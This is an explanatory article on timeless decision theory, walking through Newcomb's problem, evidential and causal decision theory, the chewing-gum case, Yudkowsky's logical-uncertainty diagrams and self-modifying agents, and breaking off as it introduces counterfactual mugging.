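# Timeless decision theory, its reception and the dispute over whether its ideas are hazardous

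## What problem was timeless decision theory meant to solve?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). He published the paper through the Singularity Institute, an artificial intelligence research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the theory, an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of the computation behind its decision, wherever that computation runs or someone predicts its result. Many people know of TDT only through Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument that a future artificial intelligence might punish people who knew of it and did not help to create it. The argument appeared on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had founded in 2009, where members were already discussing TDT.

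TDT grew out of an older dispute among philosophers about how to choose when somebody has already predicted the choice. Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and preferences ought to act. Its usual answer is to maximise expected utility. For each act, the agent gives every possible outcome a number for how much she wants it (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. She then takes the act with the highest total. For most choices this rule causes little dispute. But it does not settle which probability to use, and philosophers have argued about that for decades because of a puzzle about two boxes.

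### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. A predictor with an excellent record of forecasting people's choices sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The player may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the player chooses, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the player to take both. The player knows all of this, and nothing the player does now can change what box B contains.

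| | Box B holds $1,000,000 | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that doing so yields $1,000 more than taking only box B, whether or not the million is there. An act that does better than its rival in every possible state of the world dominates it, and the dominance principle is the rule to choose the dominant act. Yudkowsky illustrates this by supposing that box B has no back, so that a friend standing behind it can see inside but cannot signal to the player. Whatever the friend sees, she knows that the player will leave $1,000 richer by taking both.

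The principle applies only when the act does not influence which state obtains. Without this condition, a student could reason that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that an evening out beats an evening of revision in either case, and that she should therefore not revise. She would be ignoring the fact that revising affects whether she passes. In Newcomb's problem, the choice does not affect what is in the box, which is why two-boxers think the principle applies.

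One-boxers reply by pointing to the winnings. Suppose the player has watched a thousand earlier games, and the predictor was right every time. Everyone who took only box B won a million dollars, and everyone who took both boxes won a thousand. One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if two-boxing is rational.

David Lewis, a philosopher who favoured two boxes, took up that taunt in *Why Aincha Rich* (1981). He wrote that two-boxers have no control over whether the million is there, since "we have no choice between taking it and leaving it". He could control only whether he took the thousand in box A, and leaving it would make him $1,000 poorer. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had drawn a similar conclusion in 1978, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, arguing that if a good predictor pays people richly for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. On this view, comparing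 the two groups' winnings doesn't test their reasoning, because one-boxers were offered $1,001,000 and two-boxers only $1,000. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer named Chloe makes the same complaint of unfairness to her richer friend Erica, who agrees that she would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes but still thinks she chose well.

The complaint has some force, but it leaves out why the offers differed. The predictor put the million in front of Erica because it foresaw that she would take one box. The two camps disagree about whether that connection should count when she decides, given that her choice does not cause the forecast, and professional philosophers remain divided over the question.

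### Two formulas

Each camp has a formula behind it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Its standard version comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The score of an act *a* is

V(a) = Σ u(o) · p(o | a)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, u(o) is the utility of an outcome, and p(o | a) is its probability given that the agent does *a*. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The formula differs in one term:

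U(a) = Σ u(o) · p(o | do(a))

The expression do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and it distinguishes bringing something about from observing it. A person who sees a wet pavement has reason to think that it has rained, unless they have just emptied a bucket over it themselves. To compute a probability with "do" in it, one draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, deletes every arrow that leads into the thing the agent sets, and calculates with what is left. In this example, the arrow from rain to wet pavement is deleted because the person made the pavement wet, so the wetness is no longer evidence of rain.

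In Newcomb's problem, the player's earlier state of mind causes both the forecast and the choice. A CDT agent deletes the causal arrow from state of mind to choice, so she treats her choice as having no bearing on what box B contains. An EDT agent keeps the arrow and treats her decision to take one box as excellent evidence that the million is there.

Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time about one-boxers and about two-boxers alike, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, and Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, both work through this case. The evidential scores are

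V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

and an EDT agent takes one box. For a CDT agent, let *q* be her probability that the million is already in box B. Since her act cannot affect it, the same *q* appears in both lines:

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of *q*. This comparison doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, so a CDT agent will two-box however accurate the predictor is.

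An EDT agent does care about accuracy, but she needs very little of it. Call the accuracy *r*. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000r. Two-boxing is worth 1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r. One-boxing scores higher when

1,000,000r > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r

that is, when r > 0.5005. Any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time is good enough. The story's superhuman predictor is therefore partly decoration. Somebody who reads faces slightly better than a coin toss would divide the two theories just as sharply, because the prize in box B is a thousand times the prize in box A.

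### Chewing gum and King Solomon

EDT works for a person who wants the million in Newcomb's problem, but defenders of CDT have a counterexample to it that also involves correlation without causation. Philosophers call it Solomon's problem, after a version by Gibbard and Harper in which King Solomon considers sending for another man's wife. He knows that kings who do such things tend to lose their thrones, but also that the deed does not cause the revolts. Kings without charisma are prone both to the deed and to being overthrown. Another common version supposes that smoking is harmless and that a gene causes both the habit and lung cancer. Yudkowsky uses chewing gum instead, because smoking really does cause cancer and people find it hard to reason against what they know.

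In his story a study finds that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who do not. A later study finds the reason. A gene, CGTA, makes its carriers prone both to abscesses and to chewing gum. The gum itself kills the bacteria responsible, so it protects everyone who chews it:

| Share who die of an abscess | Chew gum | Do not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the gene | 89% | 99% |
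| Do not carry the gene | 8% | 11% |

Yudkowsky gives overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for non-chewers, which cannot be right. A group's overall rate has to lie between the rates for its members with and without the gene, but 90% is higher than both rates for chewers (89% and 8%), and 10% is lower than both rates for non-chewers (99% and 11%). The error does not affect the argument, which also works with consistent numbers. If 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers carry the gene, then about 85% of chewers die (0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8%) and about 15% of non-chewers do (0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11%).

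An EDT agent who knows these figures and nothing about her own genes compares 85% with 15% and doesn't chew the gum. This looks like a plain mistake, because abstaining cannot change whether she was born with the gene. She only spares herself bad news, and she gives up some protection to do so. Lewis called this "managing the news".

A CDT agent deletes the arrow from the gene to the chewing and uses her ordinary probability of carrying the gene to evaluate both acts. If half the population carries it, her risk is 48.5% with gum and 55% without, so she chews. She would chew whatever the share, because chewing lowers the risk in both rows of the table. Here dominance reasoning gives the answer that almost everyone accepts.

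So a person who wants to win the million dollars in Newcomb's game and protect her throat can't rely on either formula in both cases.

### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT deny that it gives the wrong answer in the gum case. Their argument, called the tickle defence, is that the gene presumably makes people chew by giving them a craving. An agent who feels the craving therefore has evidence that she carries the gene before she decides whether to chew. Among people with the craving, those who chew are no more likely to carry the gene than those who resist. In symbols, p(gene | craving, chew) = p(gene | craving). Statisticians say that the craving "screens off" the act from the gene. Since chewing gives her no further evidence of the gene and she would benefit from the gum, an EDT agent chews. Someone who looks for a craving and finds none can reason the same way.

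The defence fails if the agent cannot detect the craving. The philosopher Ellery Eells therefore proposed a more general version, the metatickle defence, which does not require any special sensation. He assumed that whatever causes a rational person to act does so through her beliefs and desires. If she already knows what she believes and desires, she learns nothing more about the hidden cause from her act.

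This defence also makes EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Whatever the predictor detected in the player must also work through her beliefs and desires, and once she knows those, she learns nothing more about box B from her choice. Eells accepted this result. Yudkowsky remarks that most decision theorists then regarded two-boxing as correct, so they counted the result in the defence's favour. A convinced one-boxer would count it against the defence, because the same reasoning that lets her chew gum loses her the million.

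There is also some doubt about whether the repair works. Lewis granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem, but he objected that decision theory should also serve people who are moved by something besides their beliefs and desires, or who cannot tell how strong these are. Brian Skyrms found a difficulty even for the ideal agent. In his model of deliberation, a player shifts her confidence step by step towards whichever act scores higher on the evidential formula. While she is undecided, her choice is still good evidence about what is in box B, so she moves towards one-boxing. As she becomes surer of what she will do, the gap between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing shrinks. Two-boxing brings an extra $1,000, so the scores tie when the gap reaches 0.001. Another step towards one-boxing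 would make two-boxing score higher and push her back, so she is stuck, almost sure that she will take one box but unable to finish deciding.

Huttegger tries to restart her deliberation. In Skyrms's model, the gap closes only as she becomes certain of her choice. Huttegger lets it keep closing for as long as she reflects, arguing that a sensible deliberator has no reason to stop examining herself just because two options tie. Once the gap falls below 0.001, she comes to favor two-boxing and ends up certain that she will take both boxes, so EDT agrees with CDT.

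Huttegger calls the proposal modest. It works for an agent whose choices result entirely from her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses. It can fail for a player who thinks the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can discover by reflection. That is a large exception, since Newcomb's story can naturally be read as describing a predictor who understands people better than they understand themselves. Even where the reconciliation succeeds, it gives no support to those who think one-boxing is right.

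### What separates the boxes from the gum?

Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, saw in 1969 that his strongest argument was the comparison with cases like the gum. He asked one-boxers what difference between the two problems justifies following dominance reasoning in one and ignoring it in the other. He also warned two-boxers not to consider the matter settled if one-boxers had no answer, because anyone who insists that the cases are alike still has to explain why one seems so clear and the other does not. Gibbard and Harper said in passing that the two have the same structure, and most two-boxers have agreed.

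Yudkowsky thinks there is a real difference and that ordinary judgement detects it. To test this, he invented a case called Newcomb's Soda. Subjects in a blind trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random with equal odds. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of those who ate chocolate had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda. The expected payoffs, calculated evidentially, are the same as in Newcomb's problem, $900,000 for chocolate and $101,000 for vanilla. But the structure is that of the gum case, because the choice of ice cream does not affect which soda the subject drank.

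Yudkowsky put both puzzles to four friends who had not met them before. Three chose one box and vanilla, though one of them first said chocolate. The fourth chose two boxes and vanilla. He concedes that this is a small sample. Still, the answers fit poorly with the usual assumption that one-boxers follow EDT, since an EDT agent would have chosen chocolate.

His own explanation of the difference is precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act one might later prefer not to perform. In the soda case, before drinking the soda, even an EDT agent would rather bind herself to vanilla. A promise made then is no evidence about which soda she will get, so vanilla is worth $501,000 to her and chocolate $500,000. An hour later, when she actually chooses the ice cream, she prefers chocolate.

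If a CDT agent has the same opportunity before the predictor examines her, binding herself irrevocably to taking only box B causes the predictor to expect that choice and put the million in the box. With a reliable predictor she gains $999,000 by this, and she would pay any smaller sum for a device that bound her. Once the box is full, she will wish she could break the commitment and take both. She has no comparable reason to bind herself in the gum problem. A vow never to chew, however early she makes it, does not change her genes, and it raises her risk of death by 3 percentage points if she lacks the gene and by 10 if she has it.

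A causal decision theorist can reply that it is consistent to treat binding oneself early differently from choosing late, because only the first influences the forecast. Yudkowsky's response is that the predictor forecasts people who decide on the spot as accurately as people who bound themselves beforehand, and both kinds of one-boxer leave with the same million. He admits that this comes close to restating the original disagreement, since a causal theorist cares about what the player causes and a one-boxer cares about what she ends up with. But it gives Nozick an answer that a two-boxer can check by her own standards, because a CDT agent who hears of the game in time will pay to become a one-boxer but will pay nothing to become someone who avoids gum. Yudkowsky wanted a rule whose followers would take the one box, and chew the gum, without having to bind themselves first.

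## How does timeless decision theory choose?

Yudkowsky builds timeless decision theory by changing what goes into a causal diagram. He argues that the diagrams behind causal decision theory can't represent a common kind of ignorance, not knowing the answer to a calculation. He adds a way to represent it, then has the agent treat her own decision as the answer to a calculation too.

### Two calculators

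His example has one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune. Both will multiply 678 by 987 and display the answer at five o'clock on Tuesday, and no signal can pass between them in time to matter. An inspector visits each one beforehand, checks it transistor by transistor and is satisfied that it will multiply correctly. She hasn't worked out the answer, but a trustworthy source tells her it is either 669,186 or 669,168. She gives each number a probability of 50%.

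The inspector should expect both calculators to show the same number, but she can't reach that conclusion from an ordinary causal diagram. In such a diagram, two distant events can be correlated only through a common cause. Once she knows the state of that cause, she has to treat whatever she still doesn't know about the two events as independent. The calculators may have come from the same factory, but she has already examined both machines completely, so their history gives her no further information. On this diagram, the probability that the calculator in Mongolia will show 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168 is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

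Yudkowsky uses bets to show how bad this answer is. An inspector who believed it would pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if the screens disagree in that way, since she would value the ticket at $25. But the screens will match, so the ticket is worthless. She would also refuse to pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 or Neptune shows 669,168, because she would give it a 75% chance of paying and value it at about $1.58. Matching screens guarantee that one of those two conditions holds, so she would be turning down a certain profit of 10 cents.

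Suppose somebody rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper and sends them in sealed envelopes to Mongolia and Neptune. A helper in each place rolls another die and adds the two numbers. The totals are correlated. If the total in Mongolia is 10, the slip must show at least 4, so the total on Neptune can't be 4. But for a person who has read the slip, one total is no longer evidence about the other, because seeing the common cause removes the correlation. With the calculators, the inspector has already looked at everything there is to see, and their answers are still correlated.

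The missing fact follows from what she already knows. Not knowing the result of a calculation, even though it is already fixed, is called logical uncertainty. A reasoner who saw every consequence of her beliefs would have no logical uncertainty, but people and computers don't have the time or computing power for that.

Yudkowsky repairs the diagram by adding a node for the abstract result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. Nobody can observe this node directly, so the inspector can learn its value only from something physical that she trusts to match it, such as a pocket calculator, pencil and paper, or one of the two screens. She then knows what any screen she hasn't read will show. Yudkowsky includes the node because it makes her probabilities correct, and he warns against taking the arrows to mean that a number physically moves transistors.

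Some statisticians would object that the product of two numbers is not random, so it makes no sense to give it a probability. Yudkowsky answers with a grim choice. A gunman will shoot you either if the product is 669,186, or unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, and you must pick one of these gambles. A sensible person who can't do the multiplication in time picks the first, because the second kills her 15 times in 16. In doing so she treats her ignorance of the product much as she would treat a coin toss. (The product is in fact 669,186, so she would die, but that doesn't make it a bad choice given what she knew.)

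### The decision as a calculation

Human choices have causes, and people often predict them. Someone walking to work is more likely to stop to pick up a $50 bill than a $1 bill. Medical researchers toss coins to decide which patients get a new drug, because their own choices would tend to depend on the patients' condition. Yudkowsky concludes that a diagram is inaccurate if it shows decisions without causes, and that an agent should not make an exception for her own decisions.

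To get an exact prediction, Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a mind that runs on a computer and can be copied and rerun with the same result. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and plays the copy a recording of the rules of Newcomb's game. The predictor fills box B only if the copy takes that box alone. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same recording and chooses.

Andy and his copy are like the two calculators. An observer could examine Andy's entire state at 7 a.m. without working out what he will choose, and she would still expect him and the copy to choose alike. Her diagram therefore needs a node for the result of Andy's decision process, with one arrow to what Andy does at 8 a.m. and another to what the copy does, which determines what box B contains. Yudkowsky calls this a timeless decision diagram, and he thinks Andy should use the same one when he considers his own choice.

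A causal decision theory (CDT) agent does not predict the result of its own choice with the same causal diagram it uses for other people's. Yudkowsky describes a CDT agent called Bob, who has watched a thousand games in which the predictor was always right. When Bob sees the next player take only box B, he is confident that it contains a million dollars. On his own turn, he deletes every cause of his choice from the diagram. He reasons that the predictor has left the box empty because he is a causal decision theorist, and that it would be empty even if he took it alone. Yudkowsky objects that Bob has stopped using the diagram that predicted everyone else's results, and that he is imagining a world in which one computation gives two different answers, as if 678 × 987 were one number in Mongolia and another on Neptune.

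A causal decision theorist could accept the new diagram as a way to predict what will happen and still refuse to choose by it. Yudkowsky grants this, so TDT needs a separate rule for choosing. A TDT agent considers each possible output of the computation she is running. For each one, she supposes that the computation gives this output wherever it runs, and she works out how good the result would be. She then gives the output with the best result. In a forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky says that an agent should choose as though she controlled the logical output of the abstract computation.

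In the notation already used for EDT and CDT, the score of an act *a* is

T(a) = Σ u(o) · p(o | do(C = a))

where C is the output of the agent's decision computation. A CDT agent sets her own physical act and holds everything upstream of it fixed. A TDT agent sets C, so anything that depends on C changes along with her act, including a simulation that somebody ran an hour ago. If nobody has copied or predicted her, her act is the only thing that depends on C, and the two formulas give the same numbers. TDT agents therefore make the same choices as CDT agents in ordinary life, or at least in the parts of it where nobody is guessing what they will do.

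### Boxes, gum and a copy of oneself

In Andy's game, if his computation outputs "one box", the copy also took one box, so box B is full and he gets $1,000,000. If it outputs "two boxes", the copy took both, so box B is empty and he gets $1,000. He therefore takes one box, although he doesn't believe that pressing the button affects the money.

The predictor need not run an exact copy of Andy. Yudkowsky recalls the story of the young Gauss, who was told in class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 and saw at once that the answer was 5,050, the same answer he would have reached by adding them one by one. In the same way, a predictor might simulate Andy in rooms with walls of every colour but the right one and find that 999 in 1,000 of the simulated Andys take one box. It might then conclude that the real Andy will too, since the colour of a wall is no reason to choose either way.

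Nor does Andy have to be sure that the predictor's method matches his own reasoning. Say he gives this a probability *s*, and thinks that otherwise the million is there with some probability *q* that has nothing to do with him. Then

T(one box) = s × $1,000,000 + (1 − s) × q × $1,000,000

T(two boxes) = $1,000 + (1 − s) × q × $1,000,000

and one-boxing wins whenever *s* is above 0.001. This is the same threshold as the EDT agent's accuracy of 50.05%, because a predictor that matches Andy's reasoning one time in a thousand, and tosses a coin the rest of the time, is right in 50.05% of games.

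The gum problem takes more work, because it has no predictor and no copies. Yudkowsky asks how the statistics could have come about. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would start chewing as soon as the study appeared, and chewing would no longer be evidence about anyone's genes. For the correlation to survive among people who know of the study, carriers and non-carriers must decide in different ways. He therefore supposes that non-carriers follow EDT, without the tickle defence, and avoid gum, while the gene makes carriers decide in some other way that leads them to chew it.

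His diagram has one node for the result of the carriers' computation and one for the result of the non-carriers'. An arrow runs from the gene to the abscesses. Another runs from the gene to the act, because the gene determines which of the two computations a person runs. No arrow runs from the gene to either result, because a gene can't change the output of a fixed computation, just as it can't change the product of 678 and 987.

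Louie, who doesn't know whether he carries the gene, compares the possible outputs of his own computation. If the output were "avoid gum", everyone else who runs that computation would avoid gum too. Abstaining would then no longer be evidence that someone lacks the gene, so Louie's chance of having it would not change. He would only lose the protection that gum gives carriers and non-carriers alike, so he chews it. The EDT agent abstains in the hope of turning out not to have the gene. Yudkowsky thinks she makes the same mistake as Bob, because she imagines her own output changing while the same computation still gives the old answer in other people.

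He invented this story about the gene to fit the numbers and offers it as only one possible mechanism. If the gene worked through a craving, the diagram would look different. But the agent's computation would still not affect her genes, so a TDT agent would chew in that case too.

EDT agents take one box and CDT agents chew the gum, so TDT has so far given nothing but familiar answers, though no single rival gives both. Yudkowsky also claims a result for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose that they play it once, for these sums, and that the other player is an exact copy of the first:

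| First player's winnings | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $200 | $0 |
| Defect | $300 | $100 |

Defecting pays $100 more whatever the copy does. A CDT agent therefore defects, her copy does the same, and each leaves with $100. A TDT agent sees that the copy's move is another instance of her own output, so their moves must match. Each player gets $200 if she cooperates and $100 if she defects, so she cooperates and so does the copy. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had recommended this kind of cooperation, which he called "superrationality", and Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of it.

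Whether she cooperates depends on how likely the other player is to run the same computation. Let *s* now be that probability, and suppose that otherwise the other player's move is independent of hers. Cooperating gains her $100 if the other player runs the same computation and costs her $100 if not, so with these payoffs she cooperates only if *s* is above one half. Against someone who would cooperate no matter what, she defects and takes the $300.

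### Imagining the option not taken

A TDT agent's computation has only one result, so when she asks what would happen if it gave another, she is imagining a contradiction, like a world in which 678 × 987 is 669,168. Yudkowsky admits that this is true of TDT agents as well as of Bob. But he thinks they differ because the agent doesn't yet know which result her computation will give, whereas Bob can tell as he reasons that his imagined world is inconsistent.

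Timeless decision theory depends on logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output. Yudkowsky (2010) evaluates them with the usual method for causal diagrams, which works once somebody has drawn the right diagram. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) still treated logical counterfactuals as a promising subject for future research.

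The theories disagree about the results of acts that the agent doesn't perform, and Yudkowsky accepts that this makes all of them unfalsifiable, including TDT. He suggests that agents instead test a theory informally by trying the other option once and seeing what happens. In a version where the abscesses are not fatal, an EDT agent without the gene could chew gum for a few months. She would get fewer abscesses, although she had expected to get them as often as a carrier does. If Bob took one box out of curiosity, he would find a million dollars in it.

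He also sets a trap for Bob. Suppose that box B was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and that Bob, who hasn't yet considered what he will do, takes 63% as the probability that it is full now. Bob would gladly press a third button that takes both boxes and also bets $100, at five for one, that box B is full. He expects the bet to gain him $215 on average. He loses it because the predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes and left box B empty. To avoid the trap, Bob has to predict his own choice before he makes it.

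A causal decision theorist would use a different test, which Yudkowsky describes fairly. If an outside force that the predictor didn't know about pushes the "only box B" button for Bob, he will get nothing, just as he expected. Each test assumes one side's view of what it means for Bob to choose differently, either that he is the kind of player who takes one box or that he is a two-boxer who takes one box by accident.

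### Which problems are fair?

Two-boxers complain that the predictor rewards irrationality, and Yudkowsky agrees that some problems are unfair in this way. Suppose a predictor puts a million dollars in box A only if it expects the player to choose by alphabetical order. People who choose this way will do very well, but their success doesn't show that they are rational. Yudkowsky wants a test that separates this case from Newcomb's problem.

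His test classifies problems by what determines each player's payoff. In an action-determined problem, the payoff depends only on what the player has actually done. In a decision-determined problem, it may also depend on what sort of choice she makes at a decision she actually faces, even if somebody works out that choice beforehand. Her reasons, genes, age and method of deciding must make no difference. The alphabet game fails the test because its payoff depends on the method. Newcomb's problem passes because its payoff depends only on the player's choice, which counts once at 7 a.m., when the predictor forecasts it, and again at 8 a.m., when she makes it.

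Nozick's original version doesn't quite pass, because he added in a footnote that the predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the player to decide by tossing a coin. The gum problem also fails, because a carrier and a non-carrier who make the same choice face different risks. Yudkowsky says that non-carriers do better because the problem favours them, not because they reason better.

Yudkowsky then imagines an agent called Gloria, who knows exactly how a decision-determined problem works. She looks up what happens to people who make each available choice, then makes the one with the best expected result. In Newcomb's problem she sees that one-boxers do better on average, so she takes one box. Yudkowsky defines her so that no agent can do better on problems of this type. She need not hold any odd belief about causes. He points out that she could be a short computer program that reads a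 description of the problem and picks the best option.

Likewise, no agent can outdo a CDT agent on action-determined problems. Yudkowsky means TDT to cover both kinds of problem. A TDT agent who knows the whole problem makes Gloria's choice if it is decision-determined and the CDT agent's choice if it is action-determined. The TDT agent can also handle problems like the gum problem, which Gloria's definition doesn't cover.

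A two-boxer may suspect that Yudkowsky defined fairness to favour one-boxers, and may ask why a rational agent should answer for a forecast of her behaviour as well as for the behaviour itself. Yudkowsky replies with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man whose car has broken down in the desert promises to reward the only other driver around if she takes him home. He is a poor liar, and he knows that once he is home he will have no selfish reason to pay. The driver can tell this from his face and leaves him there. In Yudkowsky's telling, the driver cares only about money. The trip would cost her $20, and she will make it if she expects the man to pay her $100. She bases her decision on what she expects him to do, as people commonly do with one another, and has no wish to reward irrational people or punish rational ones.

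This is a good reply to the charge that only a bizarre predictor could create such a problem, but it helps less in estimating how often the difference matters. If the driver relies on the man's reputation, a CDT agent does well, since keeping a promise today causes people to trust him tomorrow. CDT agents lose only when other people can detect something about a future choice that past behaviour doesn't show. Yudkowsky says that even a dependence of 0.0001 makes the CDT calculation wrong in principle, but an error of that size would seldom change what anyone does. He also concedes that the desert case isn't strictly decision-determined, because some people blush more easily than others and some wrongly believe they are trustworthy. Gloria, as he defines her, could play it only if the driver were an ideal predictor.

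### Agents that rewrite themselves

Yudkowsky relies most on an argument about reflective consistency. He calls a way of deciding reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes that she used another. For example, a CDT agent who expects to play Newcomb's game next week would pay to bind herself to taking one box before the predictor examines her. An artificial intelligence that uses CDT and can edit its own program doesn't need a binding device, because it can add the line "in Newcomb's problem, take only box B". It would choose to do so by its own causal reasoning.

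An agent who doesn't know which puzzles are coming can adopt a general policy. In Yudkowsky's example, Reena, a CDT agent who keeps her resolutions, resolves to do what Gloria would do in any problem that is decision-determined but not action-determined. So CDT agents who plan ahead choose to stop using CDT, and EDT agents who get the chance to rewrite themselves also choose to stop using EDT.

The philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, had already considered the wish behind this argument. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, a two-boxer called Rachel admits to her one-boxing friend Irene that she would like to be the sort of person who leaves the thousand dollars, but denies that this makes leaving it rational. She envies Irene's options, as a carrier of the abscess gene might envy a non-carrier, but still thinks Irene chose badly. Yudkowsky answers that the comparison with genes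 doesn't hold, because the only thing Rachel wishes were different about herself is her decision, not some separate trait that happens to go with one-boxing.

Yudkowsky offers one more case against CDT. In this version of the game, there is a 10% chance that the predictor will wait to see the player's choice before deciding whether to fill box B, and a 90% chance that it will act beforehand on a forecast, as usual. A CDT agent who doesn't know which will happen takes only box B, because a 10% chance of causing a million-dollar payment is worth far more than $1,000. The predictor foresees this, so she wins the million either way. If a friend offers to find out whether the predictor will go first, she has to refuse, and would even pay the friend to keep quiet. There is a 90% chance she would learn that the predictor goes first. She would then take both boxes, as the predictor would have foreseen,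 and get only $1,000. Yudkowsky considers it a terrible sign when a theory of choice makes an agent willing to pay to avoid information.

Yudkowsky's claim about self-modification has several limits, most of which he acknowledges. The agent must expect to meet such problems, think about them before anyone has predicted her, and care only about results. Isaac Asimov said that he would take only box A, and an agent with that much contempt for the predictor's bribe would keep her old program without regret. Yudkowsky also does not show that the agent would choose TDT in particular. He knows of no formal method for comparing whole decision procedures, and he notes that she might prefer some third program to both her own and the edited one. A TDT agent would also have a reason to rewrite herself if a powerful being threatened to destroy humanity unless people decided alphabetically, so he confines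 the argument to decision-determined problems.

Timing creates a larger gap. At noon, a CDT agent has a causal reason to change how she will respond to predictors who examine her later that day, but not how she responds to a forecast made that morning, which she can no longer affect. She would therefore prefer a program that takes one box when the prediction is made later and two when it was made that morning. Yudkowsky's statement that Reena "transforms herself wholly into Gloria" goes further than his argument supports. The claim in his abstract, that such an agent would imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems, is easier to defend.

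Yudkowsky recognises the difficulty and tries to make the causal theorist's position uncomfortable. In one scenario, a black hole is heading for Earth. Box A contains a device with a 5% chance of deflecting it, and box B contains either a device with a 99% chance or nothing. A committed causal theorist is choosing on humanity's behalf, after the predictor has set up the boxes and left. The theorist agrees that it would have been better to adopt another way of deciding in advance and regrets not having done so, but still takes both boxes. He doesn't see this as a mistake, and an argument about what he should have done yesterday can't show him that it is one.

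### What the 2010 paper leaves open

Yudkowsky states the rule in words but postpones the formal algorithm. He wanted to add steps related to Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, which is roughly the requirement that an agent should still prefer an option on the supposition that she has decided to take it. He thought readers would need to work through an example to see why these steps were necessary. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he likewise gives only a list of starting ideas from which someone with enough background could recreate the theory, and says that a proper explanation would probably take a short book.

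He also gives no method for assigning probabilities to the results of calculations. Somebody who doesn't know the product of 678 and 987 needs a starting probability for each possible answer, and he writes that "ask a human mathematician" will do for now. He considers this a separate problem from how to choose, and in Andy's case it is, because the copy is certain to match him. But a player who has to judge how likely a stranger is to reason as she does needs such a probability, and it can determine whether she cooperates.

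Imperfect predictors give Yudkowsky the most trouble. If a predictor only approximates Andy's reasoning, its computation and his are two different calculations with related results. Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast and attaches a probability of error to it. He justifies the arrow's direction by noting that changing how Andy decides would change the forecast, but not vice versa. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". He thinks the underlying problem is his use of Bayesian networks, the probability diagrams on which his method rests, to represent uncertainty about related mathematical statements, since they are not obviously suited to that purpose. He chose not to separate decision theory from them in that paper, and he says that someone will have to replace his solution if it ever leads an agent to take a plainly inconsistent world seriously.

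Alex Altair gave a much shorter formal account in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2013). He formulates EDT, CDT and TDT with Bayesian networks, so they are easier to compare on the same problem, and concludes that EDT and CDT each fail on problems where TDT succeeds. Imperfect predictors remain difficult, because someone must first draw the network and decide which other minds, machines and forecasts depend on the agent's computation. That is easy for two identical calculators but much harder for a driver in the desert who is trying to read a stranger's face.

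## What did updateless and functional decision theory change?

A TDT agent treats her decision as determining every copy and prediction of it, but before deciding she updates on what she has seen. Once she learns which of several situations she is in, she stops considering the others. This is ordinary good practice and usually does no harm, but it costs her money when her payoff in one situation depends on what she would do in another.

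### A coin that has already landed

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a game of this kind. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor who appears in many LessWrong puzzles, tells a player that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay if it landed tails. She will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on her answer.

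Before the toss, being a player who pays is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and being a player who refuses is worth nothing. If she had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract that would cost her $1,000 for refusing. Nesov rules this out by having her learn of the game only after the coin has landed.

A CDT agent refuses, because paying causes nothing except the loss of $100. An EDT agent refuses too. She already knows the coin landed tails, so paying would give her no evidence that she will receive the $10,000.

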